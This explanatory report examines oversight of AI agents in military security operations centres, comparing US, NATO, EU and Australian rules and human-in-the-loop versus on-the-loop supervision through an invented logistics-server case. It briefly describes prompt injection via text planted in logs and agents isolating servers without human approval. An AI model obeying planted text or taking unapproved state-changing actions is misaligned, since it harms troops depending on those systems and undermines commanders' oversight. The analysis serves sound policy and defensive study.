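# Oversight of AI in military security operations centres

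## What a military security operations centre does and where AI enters it

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and systems that watch an organisation's networks for attacks and respond to them. Armed forces run SOCs, as banks and hospitals do, and their networks carry orders, medical records, supply requests and data for weapons. Most daily work starts with alerts, which are notices from a detection tool that some activity may be hostile. Part of this work has been automated for years. NATO (2018) reported that its defences dealt with most suspicious events automatically and left some to its experts. More recently, armed forces have used artificial intelligence (AI) to find intruders, and they have begun to look for AI that also acts against those intruders.

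Oversight of that AI covers the rules that apply to it, the approvals it needs, the limits on its access, the records of its activity, and the judgement of whether its benefits are worth the harm it could do. How much oversight a system needs depends largely on which part of the centre's work it is used for and whether it can change anything there.

### Kinds of software

A rule-based tool applies rules that a person wrote, such as one that raises an alert when an account has fifty failed logins in a minute. A trained classifier is a statistical model that learns from past examples and scores new activity on how closely it resembles an attack or how far it departs from normal behaviour. A language-model assistant is a chatbot connected to the centre's data that answers an analyst's questions in ordinary prose.

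An AI agent uses the same sort of language model to plan steps and carry them out with software tools. The fullest public account of what each can do for defenders is *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, a 2026 guide from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency. The guide is for security leaders in general and has no military chapter. Under its definition, people set an agent's goals, constraints and permissions, and the agent then works towards the goals over time with limited supervision, sometimes creating subtasks or further agents.

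### One alert from sensor to closure

Suppose someone logs in to a server with an administrator's account at two in the morning, and the server starts sending data to an address it has never contacted.

Sensors on the server and on the network record both events as log entries and send them to a central store. Rules handle most of the collection by filtering the entries and putting them into a common format, and a classifier can mark the ones worth keeping. An assistant helps an engineer understand an unfamiliar log format. An agent can also search the traffic for machines that send no logs and, if it has the access, switch on their logging so that later steps can use the data.

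Detection turns log entries into alerts. A rule catches a data transfer only if someone foresaw the address or the volume of data involved. A classifier compares a login with the account's usual hours and traffic with the server's usual traffic, so it can catch an attack that nobody described in advance. It also produces false positives, meaning harmless activity that it reports as hostile, such as an administrator working from another time zone. Language models play a smaller part in detection. An assistant can review log samples for moves an attacker could make without setting off an alert and suggest better rules, and an agent can run such searches on its own overnight.

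The alert then joins a queue for triage, where a person or a system decides which alerts are real and which come first. A rule sorts them by a fixed severity, and a classifier sorts them by its score. In an illustrative scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, not based on measurements, a platform combines identity, device, network and cloud data and shows an analyst the most urgent incidents. Over time, the organisation comes to trust it to suppress the false ones. An AI assistant can briefly explain an alert's ranking, and an AI agent can close the alerts it classes as harmless. Better ranking also depends on a clear idea of what defenders are looking for, which the logs do not contain. Nesburg, who has spent nearly a decade between intelligence and cyber operations and does research at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that defenders suffer less from missing data than from unclear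 ideas of what they want to know and why.

Investigation establishes whose password the intruder used, which other machines the account accessed and what data was taken. Rules attach known facts, such as the server's owner, and a classifier groups alerts that look related. The assistant is most useful at this stage because it can combine alerts, logs and forensic traces into one explanation, which spares the analyst many manual searches. An agent runs the searches itself and uses the results of each to choose the next. Unlike a rule, both may state things that the evidence does not support, and both can be misled by prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in a log that the language model treats as an instruction. The Australian guide therefore recommends that defenders check the output against the evidence before they act.

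The next step is the response action, which changes a system to stop the attack by isolating the server, blocking the outside address or disabling the account. Older automation can already do this with a playbook, a fixed sequence of steps that can block an address as soon as a rule matches or a classifier's score passes a threshold. An assistant proposes an action for the analyst to take, while an agent can choose actions, order them and carry them out for several incidents at once.

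Recovery returns the server to service. The team rebuilds it from a clean copy, changes passwords and uses rules to compare the result with a known good state. A classifier checks for signs that the intruder has come back. An assistant can draft the recovery plan and the final report. An agent could start the restoration itself, but the Australian Signals Directorate wants a person to approve destructive or irreversible changes, including system restoration and data rollback. The analyst records the finding and closes the alert.

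### Advising and acting

AI advises when its output goes to a person and leaves the network unchanged. It acts when its output changes a system. The distinction depends on what the software is permitted to do, much more than on how sophisticated it is. A one-line rule that blocks an address acts, while an agent whose tools can only search logs leaves the network unchanged. As its main safeguard, the Australian guide recommends human approval for high-impact or "state-changing" actions. It would let AI act alone only where the action is narrow in scope, approved in advance and reversible.

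The US Army's Gabriel Nimbus, with its AI additions, is an example of an advising system. The data platform gathers logs from machines across the Army's networks in near real time, according to SIGNAL Media's *Big Data Enables Artificial Intelligence on Army Networks*. The article is undated but was written while Lt. Gen. Maria Barrett led Army Cyber Command, which then presented AI mostly as a future use of the data.

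*Speed as a Weapon* (Garrett, 2026) describes two tools that the command had added by June 2026. NimbusAI is a workflow engine that flags likely threats for soldiers, and GuardianGPT is a chat interface that operators use to query the data in plain language and produce briefings for commanders. Capt. Ryan Brown, who leads platform integration for the command's data office, told Garrett that instead of digging through data for a threat, the soldier now assesses one the software has already identified and decides how to intercept it. Garrett wrote for the command's own news service and gave no measurements.

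On this account, the soldier still makes the decision but now starts from NimbusAI's findings. If NimbusAI ranks an intruder's traffic as harmless, a soldier who works only from those findings never assesses that traffic, so a system that only advises can still do harm. The Army also wants AI that can act. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* that the Army's Project Griffin is to produce agents that carry out defensive actions through tools such as Microsoft Defender.

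### Who defends military networks

The US military's worldwide network is the Department of Defense Information Network, or DODIN. AFCEA's *JFHQ-DODIN 10 Years On* describes it as a network of networks that connects the services' own networks, weapons systems and the 11 combatant commands. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) designs, builds and runs the network, and the Department of Defense Cyber Defense Command (DCDC) defends it on behalf of US Cyber Command. Lt. Gen. Paul Stanton leads both. He described this division of work to senators in a May 2025 hearing, printed as the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Defense of the Department of Defense Information Network* (2025), and put his workforce at roughly 20,000, slightly more than half of them contractors.

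DCDC got its present name a week after that hearing. It was previously called Joint Force Headquarters-DODIN, as Mavica (2026) recounts in *JFHQ-DODIN elevated to subordinate unified command; renamed DoD Cyber Defense Command*. The command directs network defence across 45 "areas of operation", which DCDC says include combatant commands, services and agencies. Each service also has its own cyber headquarters. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* lists these as Army Cyber Command, Fleet Cyber Command, the 16th Air Force and Marine Corps Forces Cyberspace Command.

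In the United Kingdom, Cyber and Specialist Operations Command is responsible for defending the forces' networks. It is a fourth military command alongside the navy, army and air force, according to its *About this blog*. The army also has its own round-the-clock centre within a signals regiment. The regiment also sends protection teams on operations, according to the British Army's *13 Signal Regiment*.

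The NATO Cyber Security Centre watches over NATO's own networks day and night, according to *NATO Cyber Security Centre* by the NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA). The alliance plans to turn it into an Integrated Cyber Defence Centre by 2028, the Atlantic Council notes. NATO is also adopting AI for this work. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models* reports that NCIA is working with OpenAI, and that OpenAI's programme for defenders covers investigating suspicious activity and testing fixes.

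### What is different in a military centre

Military networks are separated by level of secrecy, and many are old. The Pentagon keeps separate networks for unclassified and secret traffic, NIPRNet and SIPRNet. Barrett told SIGNAL Media that some early products could not cope with the networks' size, so separate enclaves developed that differed from one another, and some of the networks her command had to help lacked the right sensors. She compared investigating such a network to "walking into an empty room", and AI has nothing to analyse there either. The Army has since merged many of its networks. NATO is merging several of its secret ones, and NCIA expects final acceptance of the combined network, for 32 locations, at the end of 2027, according to its *NATO Communications and Information Agency Annual Report 2025*.

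Automatic action is riskier on older networks because fewer people can predict what a change will do. In September 2026, Stanton said the military had put off maintaining its networks for three decades (Lawrence, 2026, *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’*). Two months later, he asked an audience of military data specialists to imagine an automated configuration change on the networks they run, and its second- and third-order effects (Harper, 2026, *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era*).

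Those effects can reach people under fire, whereas isolating a suspect laptop in an office disrupts one employee's afternoon. In September, Stanton gave the example of an infantryman whose radio depends on the circuit that an agent reconfigures. He called cutting communications while troops are in contact with the enemy "an unacceptable risk". He had told the senators the year before that how people use a system determines how to defend it.

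The opponents are often states. NATO reported in 2018 that most targeted attacks on its networks came from state actors. Chatham House's *CyberEM Command* (2025) repeats the defence secretary's figure of more than 90,000 attacks on British military networks in two years, all below the threshold of armed conflict, but does not say how the ministry counts an attack. State operators run campaigns, so in Stanton's view an incident on one part of the DODIN is probably linked to incidents elsewhere on it. His testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee also describes steering intruders to places where defenders can observe them. With that approach, the fastest isolation is not always the best, because isolation also ends the observation.

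Finally, a commander owns the risk. JFHQ-DODIN's *A Unified Force Approach to Managing Risk to the DoDIN* (2025) describes the American arrangement. Each of the 45 areas has a commander or director, the "asset owner", who has authority over its network operations and its defenders and answers for the risk to the mission. The "mission owner", who needs the asset to do a job, may belong to another organisation with no authority over the area. Cyber security service providers do the monitoring and see the alerts.

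### The logistics server

Suppose the server from the two o'clock alert is a logistics server, through which a deployed unit requests fuel, ammunition and spare parts. The case is invented, but soldiers do train for similar ones. *179th Cyber Protection Team Integrates Artificial Intelligence into Defensive Cyber Operations Training* (Hull, 2026) describes how the US Army team trained to defend logistics, deployment-planning and medical systems.

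An AI agent on the night watch connects the strange login with the outgoing data and reports a probable intruder. It has permission to isolate the server, which means cutting every connection except the one the defenders use. Isolation stops the intruder, but it also stops the unit's supply requests until the server is reconnected.

Leaving the server connected is also risky. An intruder could read the requests to learn what the unit lacks, alter them, or move on to other machines. But the agent may be mistaken. If the login belongs to an administrator who is moving a backup, isolation interrupts the unit's supplies with no security benefit.

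It is unclear whether isolating the server passes the Australian test for letting AI act alone. Isolation is narrow in scope, a commander could approve it in advance, and it is technically reversible because an analyst can reconnect the server in a minute. But it clearly changes the system's state, and reconnecting the server does not make up for the hours in which the unit's requests went unanswered. The answer matters to the analyst on watch, the area commander who owns the server, the mission owner and the unit, but only the analyst is certain to be looking at a screen.

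### The commanders' case for speed

Commanders who want AI to act give the volume of data as their first reason. The Army's sensors produce more data than its analysts can follow, and Brown told Garrett that the difficulty was making sense of it fast enough to use it.

Officials also cite the speed of attackers as a reason to use AI. Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, NATO's assistant secretary general for cyber security, says that years could once pass between the discovery of a software flaw and its use in an attack, and that AI could shorten the gap to hours or minutes. UNN's *NATO engages OpenAI and Microsoft amid cyber threats from Russia and China* repeats the remark from another outlet. Stanton said in September that zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that attackers can exploit before a fix exists, had increased tenfold, and that AI lets an attacker chain together flaws that look trivial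 one by one. The shorter gap and the tenfold increase are officials' estimates without published data.

The number of attacks matters too. In 2026 the Army invited 15 technology companies to the Pentagon to work through a scenario in which an adversary launches thousands of autonomous attacks at once. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, described the exercise at the conference that Lawrence covered in August. If every response had to wait for a person, the attacks would continue in the meantime.

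In November, Stanton described AI, which the Trump administration now calls "super intelligence", as an "accelerant" on everything his organisations are responsible for. Harper reports that Stanton thinks the Pentagon must automate configuration changes and conduct its cyber defence "agentically", or fall behind adversaries who attack with AI. On the logistics server, the intruder keeps copying data while the analyst tries to reach the area commander.

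## Which rules apply to AI that defends military networks

No published American, NATO or European Union rule appears to require a person to approve each action that AI takes to defend a military network. The closest is a Pentagon instruction from September 2026, which requires a person to approve certain code that AI writes. Classified rules may be stricter, and a commander can order an AI agent to wait for approval even if no rule requires it.

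"Approval" can mean several things. Senior officials can approve a tool before anyone uses it. A commander can approve a type of action in advance, such as blocking any address on a known list. An analyst can approve a single action, such as isolating one server. Most rules on military AI deal with the tool, and an agent approved only as a tool can take thousands of actions that no person has looked at.

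### Directive 3000.09 and its cyber exclusion

The best-known American policy on military autonomy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It binds the whole department, and its central rule is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development, and again from a similar group of three before troops receive them.

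None of the directive's requirements apply to network defence. It excludes both "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities" and autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". An agent that isolates a friendly server is excluded on both grounds, so it would remain outside the directive even if the Pentagon removed the cyberspace exclusion. That exclusion matters more for offensive tools, which might otherwise count as weapons.

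Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version of the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service. A revision a decade later kept the directive's cyber exclusion. Michael Horowitz, the official tasked with the revision, traced the exclusion to the first version, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

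The directive gives no reason for the exclusion, but its other rules suggest one. A weapon must complete its engagements within a set time and geographic area, and if it cannot, it must stop or get further input from its operator. Those limits make sense for a missile but very little sense for a login on a server. The review process would also be a poor fit, because a modified weapon needs fresh senior approval when its algorithms, or the countermeasures it is likely to face, differ substantially from those that officials approved. Defensive software changes whenever attackers change their methods, so the same rule could require the under secretaries to review a network tool again every few weeks.

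The case against the exclusion is that a SOC faces similar risks to those the directive exists to prevent. The directive aims to prevent an "unintended engagement", in which the machine acts on the wrong target or an outsider interferes with it. In a SOC, a false positive can lead an agent to isolate a healthy server, and an intruder can steer an agent through text planted in a log. Several of the directive's requirements would also suit a SOC well, such as realistic tests against adaptive adversaries, clear feedback on what the system is doing, and a procedure for switching functions off. The exclusion removes these requirements as well as the senior review, which is more than the argument for it justifies.

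Outside critics of the directive have mostly wanted it to cover more of the software used in strikes. CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues in *Defining Autonomy* that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* calls for tighter definitions, partly because people use terms such as "agentic warfare" interchangeably with older ones, but neither its argument nor CSIS's is about network defence.

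Even if the 2023 directive fully covered AI that defends military networks, it would not require a person to approve each action. A Defense Department official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". A human is in the loop when the AI's action waits for a person's approval, which the directive does not require. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" without specifying when a person must decide. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition.

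The exceptions to the senior review support the same conclusion. One covers weapons that select and engage incoming equipment, such as missiles, under an operator's supervision during very fast or massed attacks on a base or ship. Another covers autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. An AI agent defending a network against thousands of simultaneous intrusions resembles both. By analogy, the directive would probably let it act under supervision without the senior review, and perhaps without anyone approving each action.

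The directive also reproduces the Pentagon's five AI ethical principles, which the secretary of defense adopted in February 2020. They apply to the department's AI in general, including AI in a SOC, and require it to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The first principle requires personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for how they use AI. Reliability calls for "explicit, well-defined uses" and testing within those uses, which is a demanding standard for an agent with a broad instruction to defend a network. Governability means that people can disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour, although deactivating an agent after it has isolated the wrong server does not prevent the outage.

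### From NSM-25 to NSPM-11

For a while, a second set of rules covered AI on military networks. President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) in October 2024, and a companion framework set out what agencies had to do. For uses the framework classed as high-impact, an agency had to weigh the expected benefits against the risks before use, test the system, and arrange human oversight with clear accountability. The agency's chief AI officer could waive a requirement for a limited time, for example if complying would seriously impede critical operations.

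This framework applied to AI in national security systems, a legal category that includes most military and intelligence networks. Its list of high-impact uses concentrated on those such as identifying or classifying individuals, and did not single out routine network defence. An agent that isolates servers would therefore have faced the stricter duties only if officials judged it a significant enough risk. The agency would then have had to oversee the agent, without having to approve every step.

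On 5 June 2026 President Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" through NSPM-11, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). The memorandum gave the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security rules for these networks, and the director of the Office of Management and Budget 90 days, until 3 September, to issue a policy on AI in national security systems. The repeal took effect immediately, so until the new policy was issued, agencies had neither the old duty to assess high-impact uses nor a replacement for it under NSPM-11.

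Under NSPM-11's general requirements, the AI that agencies adopt must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct them where necessary. An agent that isolates a server and gives the analyst a button to reconnect it would probably meet that definition, because monitoring and correction can both happen after the action.

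The 2024 duties could return in some form. Under NSPM-11, the new policy should match the rules for civilian agencies as far as appropriate. Those rules include a 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, which also requires impact assessments and human oversight for high-impact AI and allows waivers. Cyber defence would then pose the same difficulty as before, because the stricter duties would depend on whether officials regard isolating a server as high-impact.

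The administration argues that its predecessors imposed "undue bureaucracy that hampered the pace of AI adoption" and left the forces dependent on single suppliers, while competitors built military AI with little regard for human oversight. It relies on the chain of command for accountability. The argument about pace has some force for network defence, because a network stays exposed while paperwork delays a better tool. But the memorandum gives no example of a tool that NSM-25 delayed. A clear chain of command helps after a mistake by establishing who must answer for it, but it does little to prevent the mistake.

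Critics in Congress have concentrated on weapons. Senator Ruben Gallego told NOTUS that he did not want the department to "move so fast" that it adopted policy without thinking through the consequences. He was worried about taking people out of decisions to kill. Horowitz was less concerned about the coming revision because he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons, but he would like Congress to protect the human role in decisions on force. Senator Mike Rounds expected any policy to be out of date within six months, a problem that the annual reviews required by NSPM-11 would partly address. None of the three was discussing an agent that takes a server offline by mistake.

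NSPM-11 also makes it harder for a company to impose a human check of its own. Agencies must ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can block or disable AI that the forces depend on. Liang reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already told the department in January to make suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Pentagon then took what Liang calls coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Since no published law requires human approval of defensive cyber actions, a supplier that made such approval a condition of sale would be restricting a lawful use.

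The memorandum set the same 90-day deadline for updating Directive 3000.09. In late July Just Security still described the update as pending. No new version appears to have come out since the deadline, so the 2023 text, with its cyber exclusion, is the latest public version. The department could have issued an update without releasing it. NSPM-11 contains no instruction to keep or drop the exclusion, but it provides for a classified annex, which could contain rules on cyber operations.

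### Rules for the networks themselves

The White House issued NSPM-12, its *National Policy for the Cybersecurity of National Security Systems* (2026), a week after NSPM-11. It is more relevant to a SOC's daily work than NSPM-11 because it governs how agencies defend these systems, whether or not they use AI. It re-establishes the Committee on National Security Systems, which consists of officials from the Pentagon, the intelligence community, the budget office and the National Security Agency (NSA). Agencies must comply with the committee's directives.

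The committee can direct an agency to take "any lawful action" on a system to protect it from a known or reasonably suspected threat. The NSA's director can issue emergency directives when the threat is substantial. In both cases, the agency that receives the order chooses whether an analyst or an AI agent carries it out. NSPM-12 mentions AI only in a passage on cloud computing, where it cross-references NSPM-11, and it contains no rule on approving what AI does.

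Under NSPM-12, the committee could issue a directive requiring a person to approve any action that disconnects a military server, and every agency with such a system would have to follow it. Commanders could object, though, that NSPM-12 also bars implementation measures that impede the department's activities. The memorandum also orders new standards for reporting incidents on these networks and leaves the reporting thresholds to officials. If the thresholds include outages that defenders cause, the government would begin to collect evidence on how often AI isolates the wrong machine.

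A Pentagon instruction called "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on 8 September 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, it requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to functions that are critical to security or safety. Development teams must treat AI-generated code as unverified, and they remain fully accountable for the result.

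The instruction covers software development, but the line between that and incident response is blurred. It counts scripts as code, and an agent might write a script to reconfigure a router during an attack. Someone must review the script before it becomes part of a codebase, but the position is less clear if the agent runs it once and discards it. An agent that isolates a server with an existing function of Microsoft Defender writes no code. An AI may therefore need a person's approval to edit the program that isolates machines, but not to use it. This is probably because defenders often cannot wait a day for a review, as developers usually can.

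### What Congress has passed and proposed

Congress sets rules for the Pentagon mainly through the National Defense Authorization Act, an annual law on defence policy and spending levels. The act for fiscal year 2026, now in force, has a subtitle on AI among its cyberspace provisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). LawAI, a legal research organisation, considers two duties especially notable. The Pentagon must set up a steering committee of senior officials to form policy on the governance and risks of advanced AI, and it must develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses. Assessing a model could affect which agents a SOC can buy, but it would not require an analyst to approve an agent's actions on a server.

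The 2027 act is still two competing bills. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes their status in mid-November. The House passed its bill in July by 216 votes to 212. The Senate has not taken up its own version since a procedural vote failed that month, and committee staff are negotiating a compromise. If Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027, both bills expire and Congress starts again under Democratic committee leaders.

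The Senate bill is more detailed on human control. According to Liang, it would write the directive's review process into law and require that operators can supervise a system, intervene or stop its action, and fall back on manual control. Systems would have to give their controllers adequate monitoring data and keep records of how they selected targets. Most of these requirements describe a human on the loop, where the AI acts unless a supervising person stops it. The wording about targets and "the use of force" suggests that its drafters had weapons in mind, and public accounts of the bill do not make clear whether it would cover defensive cyber tools. NOTUS adds that the bill does not spell out what human judgment would look like.

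The same bill would direct the Pentagon to build an ecosystem for deploying AI agents "at scale and speed", according to Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026). The Pentagon's operational testing office would check that systems covered by the new framework work against realistic adversaries, but the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, Liang reports.

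The House subcommittee text from May would extend Pentagon policy beyond weapons to AI that supports, recommends or materially influences decisions on the employment of force. That scope is broader than the 2023 directive's, since it would cover some software that only advises. Official summaries in the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* list approval, testing, human involvement and auditability among the subjects for new requirements. However, the provision would probably not cover most of what a SOC does, because cutting a friendly server off from its own network is hard to describe as force.

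The bills' plans for recording AI failures may matter more to defenders. The House text would create a programme to report and fix AI incidents anywhere in the department, including in day-to-day operation, and its summary does not limit the programme to weapons. The Senate bill would set up a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If the repository covered SOCs, records of near misses would be especially valuable. When an analyst stops an agent from isolating the wrong server, nothing breaks, so without a record few people would learn that the human check had worked.

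### NATO, the European Union and Australia

NATO's Principles of Responsible Use, which the allies adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, resemble the Pentagon's. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, quotes NATO's standard of "appropriate levels of judgment and care", with clear human responsibility. It also quotes the British equivalent, "appropriate human oversight", from the defence ministry's publication JSP 936. Both standards commit armed forces to keeping people responsible, but a national force could meet either one in very different ways, depending on what it considers appropriate. It could have people approve every isolation, or have them review the isolations once a week.

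The European Union's AI Act sets binding, detailed duties on human oversight, but Article 2 excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Because of the word "exclusively", a company that sells the same security product to hospitals and armies may still have to meet the act's requirements for the civilian version. The army may then receive a product with the required features built in, though its own use of the product remains outside the act.

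Australia's government-wide policy on responsible AI, in force from September 2024, excluded the defence portfolio. The most relevant Australian text is still the Australian Signals Directorate's guide. Its call for human approval of high-impact actions fits a SOC better than anything in the American directives, but commanders do not have to follow the guide's advice.

### Binding rules, principles and advice

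An agency or its staff must follow a binding rule. A principle also expresses a commitment, but they have to work out what it requires in a given case. They have no obligation to follow advice.

| Instrument | Status | Does it cover AI that defends a military network? | Must a person approve each action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Binding rule | No, it excludes cyber capabilities and non-weapons | No, even for weapons |
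| Pentagon AI ethical principles (2020) | Principle | Yes | No, but people must be able to deactivate the system |
| NSM-25 and its framework (2024) | Binding rule until June 2026 | Yes, with stricter duties for high-impact uses | No |
| NSPM-11 (2026) | Binding on agencies | Yes | No |
| NSPM-12 (2026) | Binding on agencies | It covers the networks but has no specific AI rule | No |
| "Accelerated Mission Software" (2026) | Binding rule | Only where AI writes or changes code | Only for AI-generated changes to critical code |
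| Defence authorisation act for 2026 | Binding law | Yes, through the assessment of models | No such duty among the main AI provisions |
| Defence authorisation bills for 2027 | Proposals | Unclear | No such duty in public accounts |
| NATO principles (2021, revised 2024) | Principle | Yes | No |
| EU AI Act | Binding law | No, if the use is exclusively military | No |
| Australian Signals Directorate guide (2026) | Advice | Yes, as advice to defenders in general | Recommended for high-impact or state-changing actions |

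### The rules and the logistics server

The first legal question is whether the logistics server is a national security system. One part of the definition in American law covers systems critical to a military mission but excludes routine business applications, such as logistics. A server that handles a deployed unit's ammunition requests is hardly routine, but a lawyer could argue that it is. The White House avoided most of this argument in NSPM-12 by also including Pentagon systems that process information whose disruption would have a debilitating effect on the department's mission. The server very probably qualifies on that basis.

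Suppose the agent connects the two o'clock login with the outgoing data and isolates the server by itself. Directive 3000.09 does not apply. The software instruction does not apply either, because the agent used an existing tool and wrote no code. The ethical principles and NSPM-11 do require that people be able to monitor the agent, correct its actions and switch it off. But if the agent has permission to isolate servers, it has broken no published rule, even if the login turns out to be an administrator moving a backup.

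The published rules would also allow the area commander to forbid the agent from acting alone. The commander could order it to wait for the analyst whenever a server supports troops in the field, or to act alone only on office machines. None of these rules gives the mission owner, whose unit needs the ammunition, a right to be consulted before the server goes offline. If the commander has given no order, the decision rests with whoever set the agent's permissions, who may be an engineer who did so months earlier and had never heard of the unit.

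## Human in the loop and human on the loop

Whoever sets an AI agent's permissions also decides when a person becomes involved. A person can approve an action before it happens, watch the agent and stop it if necessary, or review what it did afterwards. These arrangements differ most in practice when the person is busy with something else.

### Three forms of supervision

With a human in the loop, the agent reports the probable intruder on the logistics server and waits for the analyst's permission to isolate the server. If the analyst is dealing with another incident, the server stays connected. The unit's supply requests still arrive, but an intruder can keep copying data.

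With a human on the loop, the agent can isolate a server without the analyst's permission. It might first give the analyst sixty seconds to stop it, which allows the analyst to prevent a wrong isolation. Or it might isolate the server at once and offer a button to reconnect it, which only allows the analyst to shorten the isolation. In either case, the server goes offline if the analyst is busy.

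With review after the act, which some writers call "human out of the loop", the agent isolates the server and someone examines the decision later, perhaps the next morning. The reviewer can reconnect the server, correct the agent's instructions and look for the same mistake elsewhere, but can't undo harm the isolation has already caused, such as a delay in supplying ammunition to a unit that needed it during the night.

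A commander who chooses between approval and a veto is therefore also choosing what happens when nobody answers.

### Five levels of autonomy

*A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) proposes a finer scale, adapted from the levels engineers use for self-driving cars.

| Level | What the AI does | What the analyst does | On the logistics server |
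|---|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | Nothing | Reads the logs and carries out every response | The analyst finds the login and isolates the server |
| 1, assisted | Ranks alerts and recommends steps | Makes every decision | The AI marks the alert as urgent and suggests isolation |
| 2, semi-autonomous | Handles routine detection and prepares responses | Approves critical actions | The AI prepares the isolation and waits for approval |
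| 3, conditionally autonomous | Carries out defined responses alone | Supervises, and takes the cases that the AI passes on | The AI isolates the server unless it classes the case as critical or ambiguous |
| 4, fully autonomous | Handles incidents from detection to recovery | Sets policy and audits decisions from time to time | The AI isolates and restores the server, and the analyst may read about it later |

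Mohsin and colleagues' labels differ from common usage. At level 2 the AI waits for approval, which most people would call a human in the loop, but they class levels 2 and 3 together as "human-on-the-loop". The heading for level 3 contains "Human-in-the-Loop", although the text below it describes analysts who supervise and step in only for exceptions.

Other writers use "human in the loop" more loosely. In *Human-In-The-Loop (HITL), the sticking plaster for AI security in defence* (2025), written for the British AI security laboratory LASR, Stuart Nelson of the innovation company Plexal applies the term to any design in which operators can supervise, intervene or override. This includes both systems that wait for a human's approval and systems that act unless a human vetoes the action. A commander who buys a system with "a human in the loop" should therefore ask what the system does when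 the human does not respond.

Mohsin and colleagues also give a formula for how much autonomy a task should have:

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

A is autonomy, C is the task's complexity, R is its risk and T is the analysts' trust in the AI, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The two λ terms are weights. Trust depends on the AI's explainability, past performance and uncertainty. Human involvement is 1 − A.

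Suppose isolating the logistics server has a complexity of 0.4 and a risk of 0.9, and both weights are 0.5. With trust at 0.5, autonomy is about 0.68, which lies between the ranges for levels 2 and 3. With trust at 0.9, autonomy rises to about 0.94, which is level 4, although the risk to the unit is the same. At full trust the second bracket is zero, so the formula gives complete autonomy however dangerous the action is. This conflicts with the paper's advice that people should keep control of critical decisions. A military version would need a ceiling on autonomy for high-risk systems that applies at every level of trust.

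The framework is a proposal and has not been tested in a working SOC. It was illustrated with CyberAlly, an assistant built on OpenAI's models, in a simulated port where 4 attackers faced 10 defenders. CyberAlly worked mostly at level 2. Response times fell, and analysts reversed some blocks that the AI had made unintentionally. The paper does not report how many wrong proposals the analysts approved, so it does not show whether approval worked.

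### The argument for approval

The argument for having a person approve each action depends on four premises:

1. The analyst sees the proposed action in time to consider it.
2. The analyst understands the evidence for it.
3. The analyst disagrees when the AI is wrong.
4. The analyst has the authority to refuse.

An analyst's approval stops a wrong action before it does any harm if all four premises are true, but if one is false, approval delays the response and adds little safety. If each premise held in 90% of cases, independently of the others, all four would hold in only about 66%. In practice they are not independent, because an analyst who is short of time will also understand less and question less.

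### Time to look

If an agent proposes 600 actions in an eight-hour shift and one analyst must approve them all, the analyst has an average of 48 seconds for each action. If meals, calls and the handover take up two of those hours, the average falls to 36 seconds.

Attacks also come in bursts. If 100 of the proposals arrive within ten minutes, the analyst can give each one six seconds or let a queue build up. At 48 seconds each, the analyst would reach the last proposal about 70 minutes after it arrived.

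The figure of 600 is invented, but SOCs do handle large volumes. Mohsin and colleagues cite a global survey in which SOC teams received 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them. The 4,484 is not directly comparable with the 600, because most alerts do not lead to a response action and a team shares them. Still, the survey suggests that people leave much of a queue unread when it is too long to finish in a shift.

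Forty-eight seconds is enough for an analyst to recognise an address on a list of known attackers, but not to check the logistics server. For that, the analyst would want to find out who owns the account, ring the administrator, look up the outside address and ask whether the unit is waiting for supplies. If that takes ten minutes, 600 such checks would take 100 hours and require 13 analysts on every shift.

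A veto removes the queue, because the agent no longer waits for an answer. But the analyst still has to notice the one bad action among 600 before the countdown ends.

### Understanding the evidence

An analyst with 48 seconds reads a summary instead of the logs, usually one written by the AI that proposed the action. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) cites an experiment on such summaries involving 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries that a language model wrote alone often omitted critical details or contained factual errors. When analysts and the model wrote them together, the summaries could be more readable and consistent, and took the analysts less effort.

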